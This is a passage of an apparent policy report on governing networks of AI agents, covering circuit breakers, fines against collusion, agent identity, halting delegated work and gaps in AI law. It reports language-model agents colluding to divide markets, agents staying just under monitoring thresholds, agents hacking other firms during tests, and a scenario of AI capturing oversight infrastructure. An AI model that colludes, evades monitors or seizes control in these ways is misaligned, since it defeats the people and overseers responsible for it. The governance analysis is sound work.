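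A circuit breaker interrupts harmless work if it is too sensitive and reacts after the damage is done if it is too lenient. Agents that expect a halt may also rush to finish their trades beforehand and make the crisis worse. Aiersilan and Savitt tested a simpler breaker, which froze an agent when the toxicity of its recent deals exceeded a threshold.

| Threshold for freezing an agent | Toxicity | Welfare |
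|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33.5% | 38 |
| 0.35 | 30.0% | 109 |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 144 |
| 0.65 | 32.7% | 147 |

The strictest setting was no safer than the most lenient ones and destroyed most of the market's value, perhaps because it also froze useful agents. The setting of 0.35 was the safest, but the best setting for a real market would have to be found by experiment.

Limits on growth guard against a cluster of agents gaining abilities faster than people can respond. Triggers could include a cluster taking over too much computing power, an agent creating many others, or a jump in success on test problems. The market would then isolate the cluster and limit its resources. In an emergency, it could also switch off risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

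Such a limit can block useful activity. A tax service that creates thousands of agents in the week before a filing deadline looks much like a cluster growing out of control. A harmful cluster could also avoid the limit by splitting up. If the limit is 10% of the market's computing power, five groups with 4% each can control 20% without triggering it. To prevent this, the market would have to detect that the groups have the same owner or are working together, and the market rules were supposed to make such detection less important.

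### A trial of fines against collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties change how AI agents behave. They used a setting from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which found that agents divide up markets even when they cannot communicate. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. The more they make of a product, the lower its price. The firms can compete in both products or split them, with each firm taking over one.

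One version of the experiment had no rules against collusion, and another banned it in the agents' instructions. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions of, for example, five rounds. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 100%. Each version had 90 runs, half with two copies of the same model and half with two different models.

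| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for every pair of models. Different models colluded about as much as copies of the same model, so a mix of models doesn't protect a market against collusion.

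The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The program issued penalties mainly when one firm dominated a product or concentrated on making it, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion. If both firms had cut their output of both products equally, prices would have stayed high, but the score would have shown no collusion. The program also looked for firms that changed their output together, but this didn't count towards the score. The firms' profits fell by 16%, which suggests less collusion, but part of that fall was the fines.

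The agents also received a notice each round about their status and how to return to good standing, so some of the effect may have come from this advice rather than from the money. The trial had no firms known to be honest, so it couldn't measure how often the program penalised innocent firms, and that rate would determine the cost of a bond.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) takes other methods that are used against human cartels and adapts them to AI agents. One is leniency for a cartel member who reports the others. It works on people because each member fears that another will confess first. Copies of one model may have less reason for that fear, because each can expect the others to stay silent if it stays silent itself.

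### Rewarding what the market measures

One objection to all these rules is that a market rewards whatever it measures, which is never exactly what people want. Agents can pass an audit without being safe, or persuade a judge without doing good work. Economists call this Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to evade their fixed thresholds. Aiersilan and Savitt programmed some simulated agents to stay just below the limits, and the market with these agents had the highest toxicity of the main scenarios they discuss, at 35.3%.

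Tomašev and colleagues' main answer is to use hidden, changing triggers for monitoring. A market can keep its detection methods secret and still deter violations by publishing what it forbids and how large the penalties are, since a penalty can only discourage an agent that knows about it. Tax authorities similarly publish the law but not how they choose whom to audit.

Another answer is that market operators can change a fee much faster than developers can retrain a model. If agents start rewording old summaries to avoid the database fee, the operators can revise the formula the same day. But they first have to notice the problem, and a measure that agents have learned to satisfy will keep showing good results.

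To notice it, the operators need evidence that doesn't come from the market's own measures, and little exists so far. *AgentCity* (2026), a detailed design for governing agent economies, states that its two planned experiments had not yet taken place and that its safety figures were hypotheses. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilot projects, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy supply. Researchers in such a pilot could compare the agents' scores with the electricity bill and the number of power cuts, which would be much harder for the agents to manipulate.

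## Oversight of networks that no single operator controls

Bonds, taxes and circuit breakers need a market operator to impose them, but many agents will deal with one another under ordinary contracts between their owners, or under no agreement at all. Reid and colleagues found few such dealings when they consulted companies for their August 2026 framework. Most agents worked inside one organisation or answered its customers under tight restrictions. Freight is further along, with agents from HappyRobot already negotiating rates and booking loads for operators such as DHL, though they still deal mostly with people at the carriers.

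### One shipment, three companies

Suppose a furniture retailer's agent has to get 400 chairs from a port to a warehouse. It hires a freight broker's agent, which books a truck through a haulier's agent. The retailer has no contract with the haulier.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its own agent's work and the messages with the broker | Its own agent |
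| Broker | The retailer's order, its own agent's work and the booking with the haulier | Its own agent |
| Haulier | The broker's booking and its own schedule | Its own agent and the truck |
| Nobody | The whole chain of decisions, and similar trouble in other chains | All three agents at once |

An hour after placing the order, the retailer learns that the chairs have a safety fault and must stay at the port. It cancels the order, withdraws the credential it gave the broker's agent and shuts down its own agent. The broker's agent confirms the cancellation. But the haulier's system has already accepted the booking, and the truck sets off anyway.

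Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why work can continue after a task is cancelled. In both MCP and A2A, cancelling a task only asks the other side to cooperate. A confirmation shows that the other side accepted the request or tried to act on it, but doesn't prove that work further down the chain has stopped.

The companies then have to work out who was at fault. The retailer's log shows a cancellation and the haulier's shows a valid booking. Only the broker's log could connect the two, and the broker may be to blame. If the broker's agent has made the same mistake with fifty other clients, each client has seen only one unwanted delivery.

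### Identities tied to a legal owner

The haulier needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent in a market have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this link to a car's number plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry.

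The broker's agent may be handling a thousand jobs at once, so one identifier for all of them would give little information about any single job. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes identifying each running instance, such as a single chat session, at least where a system makes payments or contacts people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

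Such links would also show how many independent parties are involved. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. A haulier that checked a broker's reputation there could easily mistake one owner's agents for many satisfied customers.

The operator of a market could run the directory there, but there is no obvious candidate to run one between unrelated companies. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for portable credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues such credentials to agents. They point to Let's Encrypt, whose free, automated certificates became nearly universal among websites, and suggest that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents. No standards body has started doing this. Commercial platforms can identify their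 own agents but have no incentive to cover anyone else's.

Payments have advanced the most. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let Australian merchants and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase. Agent protocols offer less. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), A2A standardises how agents authenticate themselves and what broad permissions they have, but other mechanisms must tie that authority to specific operations.

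The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST invited comments until 2 April on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the work may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators and buyers. The project focuses on agents inside businesses, so it would help the broker control its own agent, but the haulier would still have to decide whom to trust for information about that agent.

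### Records and incident reports

Tomašev and colleagues want agents' decisions recorded in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry contains a short code, called a hash, computed from the contents of the previous entry. If the broker later altered an entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

Separate companies are unlikely to keep one shared log of everything. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its own agents' records, and that a shared identity system allow those records to be linked. A signature proves who made a record but doesn't prove that the record is true. Still, if the broker's signed record shows that it passed on the cancellation at 10:04 and the haulier's shows that nothing arrived, an investigator would at least know where to look.

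The companies could keep most of these records themselves, while a platform or an industry consortium ran the shared part. In 2026, many business products keep audit records within one customer's systems. Extending such controls to work that crosses organisations remains a key challenge, according to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026). There is also an unresolved legal question about whose evidence should determine responsibility when a chain of agents causes harm, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

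Joined records would explain the chair delivery, but the broker's other fifty clients would learn of the fault only if somebody reported it. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor include only harms that have already become public. Reid and colleagues think the subtle failures that staff discover internally are more useful cases, but that companies keep them hidden to protect their reputations.

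Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, and would let agents report other agents. Such reports could be the only source of information about an agent that somebody runs on their own computer, where no provider monitors it. The reporting body would have to filter out large numbers of false reports, which is easier if each report comes from an identifiable party, and it would need somebody to act on the genuine ones. In early 2025, Chan and colleagues found that no reporting system run by civil society groups committed a government or the industry to respond.

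### Overseers with power to intervene

Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent bodies, staffed by trained and certified people, with authority to investigate incidents and intervene. A body with access to the records and reports could suspend the broker's agent while the other companies' agents kept working.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes building independent checks into every job. It criticizes current systems for letting one agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. It would divide these powers among three branches. Legislation sets the terms of the job, execution does the work, and adjudication checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. For the chairs, the terms might require a safety clearance, which a separate verifier would confirm before the truck left. This would prevent the unwanted delivery if the fault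 came to light before that check, but not if it came to light after the truck had left.

Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions through rules written into blockchain software. The paper's author, Anbang Ruan, acknowledges that more theory is needed about when participants would accept such decisions. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the design runs on NetX's platform and digital token. The main example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a design rather than a trial. The division of powers doesn't depend on a blockchain, since a freight association, for example, could write the terms and appoint outside arbitrators.

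At present, an overseer can usually oversee only the agents of a single company. An outside investigator examined the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that cooperated in July 2026, but one company ran them all. Companies that share a platform can agree by contract to accept an overseer, but companies whose agents meet on the open internet have no such contract.

### Stopping work that agents have passed on

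To stop the truck, somebody needs to find every job that resulted from the retailer's order. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to track delegated tasks so that overseers can halt them together, and restart them if the halt was a mistake.

Zhu and Wang set out what is needed to prove that everything has stopped. Once the retailer withdraws its authority, each company in the chain has to block further actions that depend on it, account for any it has already accepted, and sign a statement that it has done so. A coordinator compares the statements and also has to account for jobs in transit. A booking could be on its way from the broker to the haulier while the broker correctly reports that it has nothing left to send and the haulier correctly reports that it has received nothing. If a company doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits.

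The halt must also not stop work that other customers still need. If the same truck is due to collect lamps for another shop, stopping it would harm that shop. Zhu and Wang's method lets shared work continue if another customer's order is enough to authorise it, so the truck could collect the lamps and leave the chairs.

The method gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios. Cancellation alone did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but blocking the action at the point where it takes effect did. The tests involved no real providers, and persuading companies to take part may be harder than the engineering. The broker gains little by building such a system unless its clients demand it or the law requires it.

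No organisation can yet order this kind of halt across platforms. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who triggered one might have no legal protection against claims over the interruption. Even withdrawing a credential is difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on it. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which works poorly for long-running agents.

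A much simpler safeguard is a delay before commitments become final. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000, then lowers it to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to too high a price. A cooling-off period would let the company withdraw. Reversing actions later is less dependable. Chan and colleagues note that banks can void payments but nobody can undo a physical injury, and that easy reversals may make owners less careful.

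### More interactions than people can review

Automatic monitors can spare human overseers most of the reading, but Chan and colleagues caution that people ignore warnings that come too often and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. More capable monitors also cost more to run.

Reid and colleagues would require human approval only for actions with serious consequences, such as purchases above a set amount. This would leave people with far less to review. The agents in the chair shipment might exchange hundreds of messages but make only two binding commitments, one between the retailer and the broker and one between the broker and the haulier.

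Overseers could also audit a random sample of completed jobs. If one job in 100 breaks a rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a violation. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is only 3%. Such audits would catch a broker that routinely ignores cancellations, but they are a poor defence against a rare disaster, for which approval in advance matters more.

### Privacy and trade secrets

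With a complete record of the shipment, the retailer would see what the broker pays the haulier and might then hire the haulier directly. Identity records also carry risks for individuals. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and that attackers could use leaked activity logs to choose whom to target.

They answer that linking an agent to its owner doesn't require publishing the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent through the company that supplies it, so that owners don't all have to register in advance or identify themselves all the time. This protects privacy better, but the haulier would learn who is responsible only after something went wrong.

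Companies can also share findings without sharing the underlying data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by exchanging patterns instead of customer records. The broker's clients could similarly report failed cancellations without disclosing prices. Investigating a particular delivery would still require the full records, so someone would need the authority to open them.

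### Capture of the infrastructure

Whoever controls the directory, the records and the power to halt agents could do a lot of damage. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take over this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

A company that ran the directory and also sold agents could refuse to recognise its competitors' identifiers. A state could order the directory to expose a critic's agents or shut out a foreign rival's. Certifiers can also fail, and Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites without its certificate.

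Bad infrastructure is also hard to replace once everyone depends on it. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide, because the protocol that routes internet traffic doesn't verify the routes that networks announce. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

Capture of infrastructure by agents is more speculative, and Reid and colleagues say nobody has yet observed it at scale. They cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Agents are therefore building much of what other agents use, but writing a tool doesn't give an agent control over the people who run the server.

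*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that are guaranteed to be unique without any central provider. This removes the provider as a target, but somebody still has to verify who owns each agent, because a unique identifier doesn't show that. Full decentralisation would also leave nobody able to stop the network.

Dividing the powers among several overseers looks more promising. Suppose an outsider has a 5% chance of capturing any one overseer, and each overseer has a 90% chance of responding to an emergency in time. If two of three overseers must agree to a halt, the outsider's chance of being able to order one falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of a timely halt in an emergency rises from 90% to 97%. Both figures assume the overseers are independent. If one government licenses all three, or they all rely on the same AI model to read the records, a single failure could affect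 them all. Overseers in different countries would be more independent, but each would need legal authority over companies based in the others.

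## AI law built around models and capability spread across agents

An overseer that wants to halt agents or demand records from several companies needs legal authority over all of them. The main laws on advanced AI give governments some authority, mostly over developers of individual models. This suits single-system AGI, which would have one developer, but a patchwork AGI could consist entirely of models too small to fall under the strictest rules.

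### How the rules choose their targets

The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a stricter one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the stricter category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document it and inform the companies that build on it.

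California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

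The US federal framework relies on a test of ability instead. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

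| Rules | What brings a model under them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
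| US federal framework | A classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary and unpublished |

Enforcement is at an early stage. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers were due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act on 17 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law. But DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that a December 2025 presidential order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, so the state laws may not survive in their present form.

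The voluntary federal framework is hard to assess because the government has kept it secret. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finalised it in August and later declined to produce key documents about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, and describes it as a de facto licensing system. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, so other developers have reason to treat the framework as compulsory.

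### Twelve small models

Suppose twelve companies each train a specialist model with 10²⁴ operations. One is good at chemistry, another at programming, and so on. Together, their training took

12 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, 20% more than the EU threshold. But the presumption applies to each model separately, and each used only a tenth of that amount. In California and New York, each model reaches 1% of the threshold, and even the total is only 12% of it. Both states' laws also cover only models designed for generality, so a true specialist would be exempt at any size.

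Suppose that agents built on the twelve models, working together, can design a dangerous compound that none of them could design alone. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model failed every test of this ability. These laws don't require any of the developers to test the combination, and they make nobody responsible for it.

The result changes if the specialists all come from the same model. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* quotes a passage of the Act that includes computation for pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning in the EU's total. California's total includes the original training run and any further training by the developer. If one company fine-tunes a model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations into twelve specialists, and uses another 10²⁵ operations on each, every specialist has a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. That exceeds California's threshold, although a specialist would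 still have to be general enough to count. The original model would already exceed the EU's threshold. The gap is therefore widest for small models that different companies train from scratch.

Lawmakers can't close the gap just by adding up the computation of connected models. Common protocols let almost any agent contact any other, so if every reachable model counted, a ten-person company's translation model would exceed the threshold as soon as it went online. If only models that regularly worked together counted, regulators would need records of which models work together, and those records are currently split among companies. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would join a powerful network.

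In SB 53, California's legislature partly anticipated this problem, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. However, its task is to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and developers, and a network of small models would not be at the frontier.

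### How much the other rules cover

The EU threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, and the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

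If one of the twelve models orchestrates the other eleven as tools, the Commission could arguably designate that model because of what the tools add. But the Commission would first have to find out about the danger, and the designation would cover only that model. The Commission could not designate a model that is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their systemic-risk duties, deals with interactions more directly. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers have to evaluate, and techniques for safe ecosystems of agents among the safety measures. But the code applies to developers of systemic-risk models, so it doesn't cover the twelve specialists. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility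 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the code requires a developer to decide who within the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance. The commitment doesn't settle how twelve companies should share these jobs.

Many networks would include at least one regulated model, because buyers have good reason to build around the leading general models. SB 53 excludes harm by a frontier model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute. If a frontier model directed eleven small ones in a disaster, its developer could not escape the law by pointing out that the small models did most of the work. The developer may know little about the small models, though. According to DWT, New York allows for a similar problem by letting a developer state the limits of its knowledge in an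 incident report when somebody else has modified its model.

Even when one company runs all the agents, the law's reach can be uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, but that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies. One difficulty may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, as quoted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google's Gemini also got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. If such tests fall outside the Act, it may not cover a developer's largest groups of agents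 when they are least predictable.

### Rules for systems and the companies that use them

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by their use, regardless of how much computation went into training. A company that combines the twelve models into a product for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company has to manage the risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and an employer that uses the product has to monitor it.

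These duties would cover many networks that one company assembles and sells, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Sage IT's *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents*.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a complete list of their agents' external actions, because those actions determine which other laws apply. An unplanned network has no provider to make that list, since nobody puts the network as a whole on the market. A network that could do almost any task would also not be high-risk under the Act until somebody used it for one of the listed purposes.

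Ordinary law fills some of the remaining gap. A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Contracts would also let the furniture retailer whose chairs left the port despite its cancellation claim against the broker, and the broker claim against the haulier, without any law on AI networks.

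People who aren't party to those contracts have a harder time getting compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it. A person injured by two incompatible agents could therefore have a claim even if each worked properly alone. But a business that only loses money can't use the directive, which covers harm such as injury and damage to private property.

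Existing rules for groups can also fall short. Competition law, for example, punishes companies that agree to fix prices, but companies that keep prices high just by reacting to one another generally don't break the law. Pricing agents have learned to keep prices high in this way, without exchanging messages.

### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework is for organisations that use agents, whichever models the agents run on. It recommends that they limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, specify when a person must approve its actions, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it.

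For the twelve-model network, this is a better starting point than a computation threshold, because a small model with access to a laboratory's ordering system would need the same precautions as a large one. But each organisation can limit only its own agents. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk they examine, but for some they find nobody. They don't recommend laws to fill those gaps.

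In its guidance on agents, the European Commission mostly explains how existing rules apply, and it calls its views preliminary. It has not proposed a category for networks of agents.

### Rules for companies, orchestrators and platforms

One proposed remedy is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Regulators could then examine how a company manages risk across all its models, including those it uses only internally. SB 53 already does a little of this with its revenue test, but only for companies that train a frontier model.

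A company-based rule would close the gap if one large company owned all twelve specialists, but not if twelve small companies owned one each. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so several companies that jointly trained one frontier model could count as its developer. But the group still needs a frontier model, and agents that merely trade with one another are not a group of people acting in concert.

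Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight has to shift towards the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks. A law could require whoever runs an orchestrator to test the agents together, keep records and be able to stop delegated work. Platforms where agents find one another could have similar duties. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent because it requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services.

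This remedy addresses the twelve-model example most directly, because it makes somebody responsible for the combination itself. However, a florist whose agent hires a delivery agent also runs an orchestrator, so the law would need a threshold for when the duties apply. A threshold could use size, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or capability, which is hard to test. The orchestrator's operator also can't inspect its suppliers' agents, because A2A hides how they work. Like a transaction tax, such duties might also push companies to move the work inside a single model. The law still wouldn't cover a network without an orchestrator or platform.

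### Liability and insurance

When many agents contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". Company law solves a similar problem by treating the firm as a legal person, so victims can sue the firm without finding out which employee made the mistake.

Lawmakers could treat a network of agents the same way, but an unplanned network lacks a firm's assets, directors and address, so a judgment against it might be worthless. Legal personality could also let a network's owners keep the profits while leaving the losses with an entity that has no assets. For this reason, many experts opposed the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion to give advanced robots the status of "electronic person".

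Partnership law avoids the shell problem by making the people behind the group liable. In 2023, a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that people holding voting tokens in a DAO, a blockchain-based organisation, were partners and therefore liable for its negligence. The owners of agents that share profits and make joint decisions might also be partners, but owners whose agents only buy from one another would not be.

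A simpler rule is joint liability, which lets a victim recover the full loss from any company that contributed. Suppose the twelve developers are equally responsible for $12 million of harm, and three are bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets $9 million. With joint liability, the victim gets the full $12 million, and the nine solvent companies end up paying about $1.33 million each. Companies would have a strong reason to check their partners, but they might also refuse to work with small newcomers, which would concentrate the market. The victim would still have to prove which companies contributed, and that requires records linking the agents' actions.

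Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay claims. Most countries require it for cars, and US nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Insurers could also demand safety tests and charge careless companies more, though they have little data on accidents between agents to base prices on.

Shared failure is a more serious obstacle. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. If all the companies rely on one base model and fail together, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. A private insurer would probably exclude that event or charge far more than $100 million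 a year to cover it. Governments could cover the largest losses, as they do for some disasters, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that insurance was meant to make companies pay for.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators. Governments would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to reach those outcomes. Governments would audit the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

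The proposal responds to governments' shortage of technical staff, an understandable concern when an EU evaluation unit has 36 people. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this, but an audit works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count traffic deaths every year, but it has no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a lax regulator may look as good as a strict one for a long time.

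The proposal also doesn't solve the twelve-model problem by itself, because the twelve companies could choose twelve different regulators, each examining one harmless specialist. The government would have to set some outcomes for the whole network, such as how quickly delegated work stops after a halt, and require the regulators to pool their records. A regulator that specialised in platforms or orchestrators could test combinations that no developer sees, if its licence gave it access to agents from companies that were not its clients.
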